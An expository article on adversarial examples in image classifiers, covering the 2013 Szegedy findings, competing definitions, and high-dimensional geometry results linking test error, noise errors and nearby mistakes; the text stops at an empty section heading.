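# Adversarial examples and generalisation: why accurate classifiers fail on inputs that look ordinary

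## What are adversarial examples, and why did they seem a contradiction?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Such a program may label a photograph of a dog correctly but label an altered copy "ostrich", even though the two pictures look identical to a person.

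Tricks against learned classifiers predate the term "adversarial examples". By 2004 researchers had pointed out that spammers could get mail past a filter by padding it with innocent words, though the padding plainly changed the e-mail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They changed pictures so little that the change was hard to see, yet some of the best image classifiers of the day misclassified the altered pictures. This puzzled them because the same classifiers did very well on new pictures. Explaining why the result seemed a contradiction takes a few definitions.

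### Images, classifiers and generalisation

A digital picture is a list of numbers. MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, stores each digit as a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. Those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, another standard collection, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so each photograph is a point in 3,072 dimensions. Distance in these spaces only roughly matches how similar two images look. For example, sliding a digit one pixel to the left can move its point a long way, even though the digit looks almost the same to a viewer.

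A classifier is a function that takes any such point and returns a label. It divides the whole space into regions, one per label, including the large parts of the space that contain only static. The data distribution is the probability law that governs which points actually turn up, and how often. Nobody can write down this law for handwritten digits, so researchers work with samples from it. They fit the classifier to one batch of samples, the training set, and then count its mistakes on another, the test set. The test set plays no part in the fitting, so a program that had merely memorised its training images would do badly on it. The share of mistakes is the test error. Because the test images come from the same distribution as the training images, a low test error is good evidence that the classifier will generalise, meaning that it will do well on further draws from that distribution.

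### Budgets, norms and two kinds of accuracy

An attacker takes an input x and adds a perturbation, a small change to its numbers. A norm measures the size of the perturbation, and the perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest size allowed. The L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An L2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels, while an L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel slightly.

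The usual budgets are kept small so that no permitted change should alter what the picture shows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a standardised benchmark of robustness, uses 8/255 in the L∞ norm or 0.5 in the L2 norm for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 steps. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different changes. Moving all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 produces an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

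Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right under *every* perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, meaning that no known method does it in reasonable time as the problem grows. Researchers therefore run strong attacks on the classifier and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. An attack may miss a perturbation that would cause an error, so the resulting figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make a model seem more robust than it is.

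Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). It includes perturbed inputs in the training data. Each training step searches for perturbations within the budget that raise the current model's loss (a measure of how badly its output fits the correct label), then adjusts the model to reduce that loss.

### What Szegedy and colleagues found

The experiment of 2013 rests on a minimisation problem. Let f be the classifier, x an image with m pixel values, and l some label other than the one f gives to x. The task is to find the perturbation r that

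> minimises ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The last condition keeps every pixel value in the legal range, so that the result is still a picture. x + r is then the nearest picture to x that the classifier labels l. The exact minimum is hard to compute for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues used approximate solutions, and the distances they report are at least as large as the true minimum.

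One of their MNIST networks, a small one with two hidden layers of 100 units each, made no errors on the training images and had a test error of 1.64%. They measured distortion as the root mean squared change per pixel, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced the network's accuracy on the training images from 100% to 0%. They then added Gaussian noise, a random amount for each pixel, to the same images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, more than two thirds larger than the adversarial distortion, caused no errors. Noise of 0.3, about five times the adversarial distortion, caused errors on 5% of the images. The network's accuracy therefore depended on the direction of the change as well as its size.

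These were training images, which the network could have memorised, but the paper also reports failures on test images, which bear more directly on generalisation. In this second experiment, each network learned from half of the training set and then classified perturbed test images. The network of the same design as before had a test error of 2%. Adversarial distortion averaging 0.062 raised its error to 100%, while Gaussian noise of about the same size raised it to 2.2% and noise of 0.1 raised it to 2.6%.

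Linear classifiers were vulnerable too. One that worked directly on the pixels, with a test error of 7.4%, fell to 0% accuracy on its training images at an average distortion of 0.062. A heavily regularised version, trained with a strong penalty on large weights, needed an average distortion of 0.14 to fall that far, but it misclassified a fifth of the unaltered test digits. For AlexNet, the convolutional network that had recently transformed the recognition of ImageNet photographs, the average distortion over 64 examples was only 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 steps of brightness. The MNIST figure of 0.058 is about fifteen steps, so "imperceptible" fits the photographs better than the digits. The researchers report that, in every network they studied, they produced an adversarial example for every image they tried. A fair number of these also fooled networks trained separately,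 a tendency now known as transfer.

Networks developed since 2013 are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. As of April 2026, the public RobustBench leaderboard includes, for comparison, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at the 8/255 budget. The top-ranked defended model has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that nearly imperceptible perturbations also measurably reduce the accuracy of LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two openly available models that answer questions about images.

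### The puzzle and its hidden premise

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that the existence of such inputs appears to be "in contradiction with the network's ability to achieve high generalization performance". A network that does well on new images would be expected to do well on images that are "indistinguishable from the regular examples". They suggested that adversarial inputs might be extremely rare and yet lie close to nearly every ordinary one, but said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

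Adversarial examples seemed a contradiction because the network labels almost all new images correctly, and the altered images seemed not to differ from new images in any way that matters. The network should therefore label almost all of the altered images correctly, but it gets none of them right. This reasoning relies on an unmeasured assumption that a classifier that performs well on new data must also be stable in the immediate neighbourhood of each input.

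Earlier in the paper, Szegedy and colleagues describe this premise as local generalisation, the expectation that every point within some small enough radius of a training image will receive the correct class with high probability. They connect it with the smoothness assumption behind kernel methods, an older family of classifiers that label a new input by its similarity to known ones. Their stated main result is that this assumption fails for deep networks.

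Nothing in the definition of test error supports it. Write h for the classifier and c for the true label. The test error estimates

> Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)],

the probability of a mistake on a random draw x. Stability concerns a different quantity,

> Pr[there is an x′ within ε of x such that h(x′) ≠ c(x′)].

The extra words "there is an x′" mean searching all the images near each test image instead of checking only the test image itself. On CIFAR-10, if each of the 3,072 values can move up to 8 steps in either direction, a typical image has something like 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted variants. A classifier could be right on all but a tiny fraction of these and pass any test that samples them at random, yet still fail against an attacker who can find the exceptions. The noise experiments look very much like this case, since random sampling around the digits found few mistakes or none, while optimisation found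 one near every digit.

The premise was still reasonable, because a tiny change to a picture almost never changes what it shows, and people who can recognise a dog in new photographs can still do so after someone adjusts a few pixels. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, take the finding to show the limits of the analogy between human perception and what these systems do. The test error of 1.64% was a good measurement, but the expectation that a network with so low a test error would also handle tiny changes to its inputs was wrong, and that failure still needs explaining.

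### Indistinguishable to whom?

The second weak point in the argument is the word "indistinguishable". It can mean indistinguishable to a person, to a statistical test on the data distribution, or to a detector given one input, and being indistinguishable in one of these senses does not imply being so in the others.

To a person, the altered image looks the same as the original, but "the same" can be meant strictly or loosely. Gilmer and colleagues call a change an "indistinguishable perturbation" only if a human cannot detect it at all when comparing the result with the starting point. They call it a "content-preserving perturbation" if the picture still shows the same thing, even if the change is obvious. Their example of the second kind is someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and crops or refilms the picture to get it past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers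 can see the cropping but do not mind it. Szegedy and colleagues meant "the same" in the strict sense, though they supported this claim with printed examples rather than an experiment on viewers.

A statistical test compares two collections of inputs and estimates whether both came from the same distribution. More samples let it detect smaller differences. For example, a thousand tosses are usually enough to show that a coin is biased if it lands heads 55% of the time. Similarly, a large batch of altered images might differ measurably from a large batch of ordinary ones even though each altered image, taken alone, could have been a natural one.

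A detector has the harder job of judging a single input, like someone who must decide from one toss whether a coin is biased. Bunzel describes detectors as tools that flag suspicious inputs before they reach the classifier or alongside it. In some cases a program can easily detect changes that a person can't see. Most background pixels in MNIST are exactly 0, so a program that looks for faint grey in the background would catch many altered digits that look clean to a viewer. But detection also depends on whether the attacker can respond to the defence. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any fixed method of attack defines some distribution of inputs, and a defender with samples from it can learn to recognise them. If the attacker uses the defender's own model to build the perturbation, the defender has no such fixed distribution to learn.

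Adversarial examples conflict with good generalisation only if they are ordinary in the statistical sense, meaning that they behave like draws from the data distribution, because generalisation is a claim about such draws. The evidence in 2013 was that the altered images look ordinary to people, but an image can look ordinary and still be of a kind that the distribution almost never produces.

### Three definitions that usually agree

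The formal literature is similarly ambiguous about what counts as an adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues remark that there is no consistent definition, and adopt a very broad one that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Most technical work uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker moves a real input x to a nearby x′ that the classifier gets wrong. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the existing definitions into three, according to what the classifier's answer on x′ is compared with. The *error-region* definition compares it with the true label of x′, the *prediction-change* definition with the classifier's own answer on x, and the *corrupted-instance* definition with the true label of x.

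All three give the same result if the classifier was right about x and the small change didn't alter the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that both conditions nearly always hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbations. This is why many papers don't need to choose among the three.

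*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the true label does change. Altering 20 pixels of an MNIST "3" made people read it as a "5", but classifiers that had become too insensitive to such changes still labelled it "3". The table compares this outcome with that of a classifier that agrees with the human readers.

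| Definition | x′ is adversarial if | Classifier still answers "3" | Classifier now answers "5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | yes | no |
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | no | yes |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | no | yes |

On the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, the classifier that misreads the new digit has resisted an attack and the classifier that reads it correctly has succumbed to one. (These two definitions part company elsewhere: an unaltered "3" that the classifier takes for an "8" is already a corrupted-instance error, and no prediction has changed.)

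The definitions can also give different measures of a classifier's robustness. Diochnos and colleagues analysed inputs that are random strings of bits, with a true rule and a learned rule that each answer "yes" only if all the bits on some list are 1. Suppose the true list has 4 bits and the learned list has 40. To change the learned rule's answer from "no" to "yes", an attacker must switch on every bit of the 40 that is off, about 20 on average, so the rule looks very robust when measured by prediction change. Making the rule wrong takes far fewer changes. The attacker only has to switch on whichever of the 4 true bits are off, which makes the correct answer "yes" while the learned rule still answers "no" because many of its 40 bits are off. By their bound, the attacker needs to change at most 5 bits on average.

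Benchmarks of robust accuracy use the corrupted-instance comparison because only the original image has a label. This assumes that the budget is too small to change what the picture shows, which is mostly but not entirely true. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated from a small human study that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at the standard budget of 8/255. Some of the predictions that the benchmark counts as errors are therefore not mistakes.

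Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the altered input. The error region is the set of all inputs on which the classifier's answer differs from the true label. A perfect classifier has no error region, so under this definition it has no adversarial examples at any budget, although it can still appear vulnerable under the other two. A classifier with a test error of 1.64% has an error region, and whether an attacker can exploit it depends on how far ordinary inputs are from that region.

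## Can an accurate classifier have a mistake beside almost every input?

An accurate classifier can have a mistake beside almost every input, because test error counts only the inputs that are themselves misclassified. Adversarial risk is the probability that a random input has a mistake somewhere within the attacker's budget, and a single mistake there is enough. The attacker may leave the input unchanged, so adversarial risk is at least as high as test error. The definitions impose no other relation between the two.

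A classifier can have a low test error and a high adversarial risk, even in one dimension. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the classifier is wrong only on 100 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.0001 wide. Its test error is 1%. But the centres of the intervals are 0.01 apart, so every input has a mistake within 0.005 of it, and the adversarial risk at that budget is 100%. Making the intervals a thousand times narrower would reduce the test error to 0.001% and leave the adversarial risk at 100%. A test set of 10,000 inputs would then usually contain no mistakes.

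### Rare, yet dense like the rational numbers

Szegedy and colleagues suggested an extreme version of this picture, in which adversarial inputs are rare but close to nearly every ordinary input. They called the set of adversarial inputs "dense (much like the rational numbers)". A set of numbers is dense if every interval, however short, contains a member of the set. They pictured the adversarial inputs as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image would seldom hit. Two years later, *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) still listed the rarity of such inputs in natural data as an open question, for which there was only speculation about low-probability regions.

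Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational number (a ratio of two whole numbers).

This classifier has zero test error because a draw from a normal distribution, or any other continuous one, has probability zero of being rational. The rational numbers can be listed one after another, and the first can be covered by an interval of probability at most η/2, the second by one of at most η/4, and so on. Together the intervals have probability at most η, and since η can be as small as one likes, the rational numbers have probability zero. The adversarial risk is nevertheless 100% at every budget, because cutting off the decimal expansion of an irrational number gives a rational number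 as close to it as the attacker wishes. For example, 3.14159 is within 0.00001 of π.

This shows that a classifier can be right on practically every random draw and still have a mistake arbitrarily close to each one. It doesn't explain why a neural network would behave this way. Tanay and Griffin ask why training would produce such a strange rule and how the pockets would form. By their account, the only explanation Szegedy and colleagues offered was a suggestion that the high non-linearity of deep networks made it possible.

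The analogy also fails if taken literally. A computer stores every number with finitely many digits, so it can hold only rational numbers, and a program that ran this rule would get every input wrong. A network's score for each class is a continuous function of the pixels, so if a wrong class has strictly the highest score at some point, it also has the highest score throughout a small ball around that point. The network's mistakes therefore fill some volume, and enough random noise will sometimes land on them.

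In the noise experiments of 2013, stronger noise caused more errors, which also suggests that mistakes form large regions that begin some way from each image rather than being scattered finely through the whole space. Szegedy and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hardly readable and reduced accuracy to 51%. Linear classifiers also had adversarial examples, although their flat boundaries cannot enclose isolated pockets.

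### A flat boundary is enough

Suppose each input x has 3,072 coordinates, as a CIFAR-10 image does, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Suppose also that the classifier's error region is a half-space, meaning all the inputs on one side of a flat boundary. These are the inputs with u · x ≥ t, where u is a vector of length 1. The value u · x is how far x lies in the direction of u, and it follows a standard normal distribution whatever the number of dimensions. For the error region to have probability 0.1%, t must be 3.09.

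An input x outside the error region is 3.09 − u · x away from it. The median of u · x is 0, so the median input is 3.09 units from a mistake. The squared length of an input is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so a typical input has length √3072, or about 55. An attacker who knows u can therefore push the median input into the error region with a change less than 6% of a typical input's length.

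A random perturbation of the same length barely moves an input along u. Its length is spread over 3,072 perpendicular directions, so its component along u is typically 3.09/√3072, or about 0.06, and points away from the error region as often as towards it. The median input has to move about 55 times as far along u to reach the error region.

The adversarial risk at budget ε is Φ(ε − 3.09), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table compares this risk with the error rate after a random perturbation of length ε.

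| Length of perturbation | Share of inputs with a mistake within reach | Share of inputs wrong after a random perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 14% | 0.10% |
| 3.09 | 50% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 82% | 0.10% |
| 5.42 | 99% | 0.11% |

The distance of 3.09 is the same in any number of dimensions, but it becomes smaller relative to the input as the number of dimensions grows. In three dimensions, a typical input has a length of about 1.7, so a change of 3.09 would be enormous. Photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so these numbers don't apply to them directly. But in this example, a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time has a mistake close to almost every input, even without pockets or a crooked boundary.

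### Predicting the nearest mistake from errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, brought this geometry to real networks. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, but anyone can generate noisy copies of one photograph, and those copies do follow a Gaussian distribution. Take a clean image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong. If the boundary near the image is flat, the distance d from the clean image to the nearest mistake is

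> d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 1 and μ = 0.1%, the formula gives the 3.09 of the example above. Ford and colleagues give the case of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, which implies a mistake at distance 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54, so the nearest mistake is more than 20 times closer than the noisy copies that reveal it.

A neural network's boundary is not flat, so the formula has to be tested by experiment. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest mistake with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss while staying within the budget. They tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some in the ordinary way, some on noisy images, and one by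 adversarial training. For most test images, the distance to the nearest mistake was close to what the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, and its mistakes were somewhat farther away than predicted.

One of their illustrations is an ImageNet photograph of a panda. At σ = 0.08 the noise had a typical length of about 31, and the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" is at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could target any wrong class found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at distance 0.024. The rate at which noise produces one particular wrong label is therefore a poor guide to the distance of the nearest mistake of any kind.

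The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound for noisy copies rather than for the clean image. No error region of a given probability puts the median Gaussian input farther from a mistake than a half-space does. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, the median noisy copy therefore lies at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) from a mistake, whatever the shape of the error region. The half-space in the earlier example was the most favourable case, so an error region of any other shape with the same 0.1% probability would put the median input 3.09 units or less from a mistake. Whether similar theorems hold for distributions closer to real images is a separate question.

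A classifier can therefore have little robustness around noisy images unless it makes almost no mistakes on them. For the median noisy copy at σ = 0.1 to be safe at the CIFAR-10 benchmark's L2 budget of 0.5, the error rate among the noisy copies must be below Φ(−5), about 3 in 10 million. Ford and colleagues tested five networks on 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and found that all five were already nearly as robust as the theorem allows at their error rates. To become more robust around noisy images, such networks would have to make fewer mistakes on them.

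If the two kinds of failure are linked, improving one should improve the other. In these experiments, adversarial training reduced errors in noise, and training on noise moderately improved robustness to attack. Several published defences that other researchers had already broken did not reduce errors in noise. However, an adversarially trained MNIST network became more robust to small perturbations without doing better in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a boundary that is far from flat. The link also doesn't extend to every kind of corruption, since adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

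The error rate in the formula is measured on noisy images, which come from a different distribution from the clean images used for ordinary test error. A network can score very well on clean test images and still often fail on noisy ones, so these results don't show that good generalisation conflicts with having mistakes nearby.

### Why random testing misses the danger

If errors in noise predict adversarial examples, a tester might hope to find the examples by adding noise. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, showed how badly this can fail. Suppose a flat boundary passes at distance d from an input in n dimensions, and a tester draws perturbations evenly from a ball of radius R around the input. The chance that one draw changes the classifier's answer is at most

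> ½ (1 − d²/R²)^(n/2).

For n = 3,072, this comes to about 3 in 10²⁸ when the noise is five times as long as the smallest successful attack, about 1 in 10 million when it is ten times as long, and about 1% when it is twenty times as long. The formula agrees with the findings of Ford and colleagues, whose noise was more than twenty times as long as the distance to the mistake. A tester who uses noise about as long as the attack will see no errors.

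Sutton and colleagues tested this on trained networks. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, such as telling aeroplanes from cats, and trained a network on each. They attacked every correctly classified image, and wherever an attack succeeded they also tried 2,000 random perturbations, scaled to a multiple of the attack's length. The median test accuracy over a representative set of these problems was 95.8%, and the attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. With noise up to twice as long as the attack, only 0.17% of the vulnerable images had at least one misclassified copy among the 2,000. The share rose to 2.57% at five times the length and 40.57% at ten times. For two standard ImageNet networks, whose inputs have about fifty times as many dimensions, the share at ten times the length was only 2.5% and 1.4%.

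The CIFAR-10 figure at ten times the length is far higher than a flat boundary would allow. At 1 in 10 million per draw, 2,000 draws should find a mistake for at most about one image in 5,000, but they found one for two in five. One likely reason is that the attack searched along a single direction, so the nearest mistake may often have been much closer than the one it found. Curved boundaries could also contribute. The theorem explains why small noise is harmless, but its exact probabilities don't apply to trained networks.

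Two studies of training on noise measured different things, which is why their results seem to disagree. Sutton and colleagues found that it barely reduced the share of images open to attack and that large noise lowered accuracy considerably, whereas Ford and colleagues found a moderate gain in robustness. Sutton and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if an attack of any tested length up to 5, ten times the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, succeeded. If noise training increased an image's distance from the boundary from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, their count would not change.

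Their other theoretical case shows where the concealment comes from. Take a ball of inputs and cut it in half, with one class on each side and no gap between them. In high dimensions nearly all points of a ball lie very close to such a cut, so the distance that an input needs to travel shrinks at the same rate as the useful part of a random perturbation. Noise then changes the answer at a roughly constant rate, however many dimensions there are. A fixed gap between the classes makes these errors vanish from random tests as the dimension grows, although an attacker can still cross it. The margin that makes a classifier look stable is thus also what hides its weakness from a tester. (This limits noise as a way of searching for mistakes; certificates based on noise work differently, by taking a vote over many noisy copies.)

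### Attacks that leave the true answer alone

The formulas so far treat the correct label as fixed. Ford and colleagues, for example, assume that noise never changes it. But some inputs lie so close to the true border between two classes that a small change should change the answer, and the classifier gets others wrong even before an attack. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate these cases from genuine attacks. They define the true label by the sign or size of a score, and call an attack *consistent* if it changes the classifier's answer without changing that score at all.

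They then define three error rates. The robust error is the usual one, equal to one minus robust accuracy. The consistent robust error allows only perturbations that leave the true score unchanged. The consistent boundary error keeps that restriction and also excludes inputs that the classifier got wrong before any perturbation. Each error rate is no larger than the one before it. When the perturbation budget is zero, the first two equal the test error and the third is zero.

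The difference can be very large. Suppose again that the inputs are standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and that the true rule and the classifier each divide the space with a flat boundary through the origin. If the boundaries meet at an angle θ, the classifier is wrong on a fraction θ/π of inputs, so a test error of 1% corresponds to an angle of 1.8 degrees. Half of all inputs lie within 0.67 of the classifier's boundary, and an unrestricted attacker can change the classifier's answer on all of these by moving them that far. But most of that movement also brings the input closer to the true boundary, which removes real evidence for its class.

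A consistent attack must run parallel to the true boundary, so only a fraction sin θ of its length, about 0.03, brings the input closer to the classifier's boundary. By the formula of Vilucchio and colleagues, the probability that such an attack exists within a budget ε is 2Φ(ε sin θ) − 1. This probability reaches one half when ε is about 21, while a typical input has length 55. In this simple setting, an accurate classifier is hard to fool with changes that leave the evidence untouched. The result depends on the data varying equally in all directions. If the data hardly vary in some direction, a classifier can rely heavily on that direction while losing little accuracy. The boundary-tilting explanation starts from this possibility.

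The figure of 21 also overstates how much an attacker needs to preserve the label. An attack can weaken the true score without reversing it, which leaves the label unchanged even though the attack is not consistent in the sense Vilucchio and colleagues use. They therefore present their rates as lower bounds on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, with the usual robust error as the upper bound.

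Consistent attacks disappear only if the angle θ is zero, meaning the classifier has learned the true direction perfectly. More training data reduces θ, but under the model's assumptions even the best possible method can't bring it to zero with a limited number of examples per dimension. Some vulnerability to these attacks therefore comes from learning from finite data. The exact formulas cover linear classifiers and Gaussian inputs and leave out how deep networks learn their own features, so they can't be used to determine how much of an image classifier's vulnerability has this cause.

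### Mistakes that people do not make

All of these calculations start from an error region, or from a classifier that differs from the true rule, and work out how close the mistakes must be. They do not explain why a network is wrong about those inputs. The isoperimetric inequality applies to any way of labelling noisy pictures, including a person's. If people misread one noisy copy in a thousand, half of the noisy copies would lie within 3.09σ of one they misread. People must therefore make far fewer such mistakes than networks do, or make them on pictures that really are ambiguous.

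Training on noisy images is not enough to give a network this ability. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of 0.15, it reached 99.9% accuracy on those images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. They also point out that networks that do very well on clean test images still make some mistakes on them that no person would make.

Ford and colleagues' most striking case involves no attacker. They took an ImageNet network trained on noisy pictures and tested it on a benchmark's heaviest Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise themselves, but 10% accurate on the benchmark's published files, which store the noisy pictures as compressed JPEGs. It labelled one noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed copy "submarine" with 52% confidence. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions, and the geometry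 does not explain its effect on the network.

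## Does high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

High dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable only if the data fill enough of their space, and photographs probably do not. In 2018 four papers proved that, under various assumptions, most inputs have a nearby adversarial example. All four proofs rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional distributions almost all of the probability lies close to any set that is not too small. Researchers have since debated whether real images meet the assumptions.

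### Why most inputs are close to any large set

On a globe of radius 1, the northern hemisphere and the narrow strip within 0.1 of it, measured along the surface, cover 55% of the area. In 500 dimensions, the equivalent region covers at least 94.8%, by a bound that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) take from earlier geometry in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so with 500 coordinates each one is typically only about 0.045 in size, and most points lie close to any given equator.

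The same holds for any other set that covers half the sphere. Expanding a set adds a layer along its boundary, and the hemisphere grows the least of all such sets. Mathematicians call these results isoperimetric inequalities, after the classical theorem that a ball has the smallest surface area for its volume.

For Gaussian inputs, the set that grows the least is a half-space like the one in the earlier example. If a region has probability Φ(a), the inputs within a distance ε of it have a probability of at least

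> Φ(a + ε),

and for a half-space exactly that. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of Gaussian inputs wrong. If all its mistakes lie beyond one flat boundary, the median input is 2.33 units from a mistake. If half of them lie beyond one boundary and half beyond another on the opposite side, each boundary is farther out, at 2.58, but the median input is only 1.90 from the nearer one. As in the earlier example, these distances are the same in any number of dimensions n but become small relative to a typical input, whose length is √n.

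### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*), tested trained networks on data whose distribution they knew exactly. Each input was a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radius 1 and 1.3, and the network had to identify which sphere the point was on. A program can classify every point perfectly by measuring its distance from the centre.

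They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere, and it made no mistakes. They then ran an attack that moved each point only along its own sphere, so that the true label could not change, and found mistakes near randomly chosen points. On the inner sphere, the nearest mistake was 0.18 away on average, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart and the closest pair among 10,000 was 1.25 apart.

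Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest mistake can be at most about

> Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where p is the accuracy on that sphere. The best case is a spherical cap, the part of the sphere that a half-space cuts off. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of less than 2 in a million. The researchers trained 60 networks, with three architectures and five amounts of training data, and compared them with this limit while their errors were still frequent enough to count. The measured distances were all close to the largest possible. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters did about as well as a far simpler one.

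The theorem doesn't explain why any mistakes remain. The simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, partly explains this. In suitable coordinates z₁ to z₅₀₀, its boundary is α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1, and the network is perfect if every coefficient α lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the permitted range. A random point mixes all 500 coordinates, so the errors from coefficients that are too large and those that are too small nearly always cancel out. An attacker can move the point towards the coordinates with bad coefficients so that the errors no longer cancel.

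Training can introduce such faults. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect boundary and trained it further, the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack found mistakes again. Training minimises the average loss, and in high dimensions a boundary can be badly wrong in some directions with almost no effect on that average.

High dimension alone therefore does not make adversarial examples unavoidable on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a near-perfect robust classifier for the same data, based on the distances between points. Pairs of points are about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and about 1.84 apart on the outer sphere. Linking all points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41 joins the inner points into one dense cluster and leaves the outer points unlinked. But high dimension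 seems to make an ordinary network's mistakes much harder to remove. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the first experiment in 10 to 90 dimensions, the attack eventually found no mistakes, whereas in 100 dimensions it found them at an average distance of 0.7.

### Any classifier that makes some mistakes

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument from spheres to every distribution in which measure concentrates. Their proof expands the error region twice. Suppose the region has probability 1%. The first expansion adds all inputs within some distance b of it, and for a large enough b the expanded region contains more than half of the distribution. Otherwise, the inputs farther than b from the error region would make up at least half, and concentration would place all but a tiny share of inputs within b of them. The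 error region would have to fit into that tiny share, which is impossible once b is large enough to make the share smaller than 1%. Because the expanded region contains more than half of all inputs, concentration applies to it directly, and a second expansion covers nearly all inputs.

The proof doesn't require identifying the shape that grows the least, so it covers many more spaces than the earlier results, including strings of independent symbols and even orderings of a list. For n independent symbols, the attacker needs to change only a constant multiple of √n of them. However, the constants are larger than in the earlier results. They are known for some cases, such as a picture whose 3,072 pixel values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If a set of such pictures has probability 1%, then by an inequality that Shafahi and colleagues use, an attacker can move at least 99% of all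 such pictures into the set by changing at most 169 values in each. That is about one value in eighteen, though the changes may have to be large.

Pictures with independent pixel values would all look like static, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Mahloujifar and colleagues left it to future work to determine whether measure concentrates in the space of real images. Their theorem also does not cover perfect classifiers, which have no error region.

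### Results that include perfect classifiers

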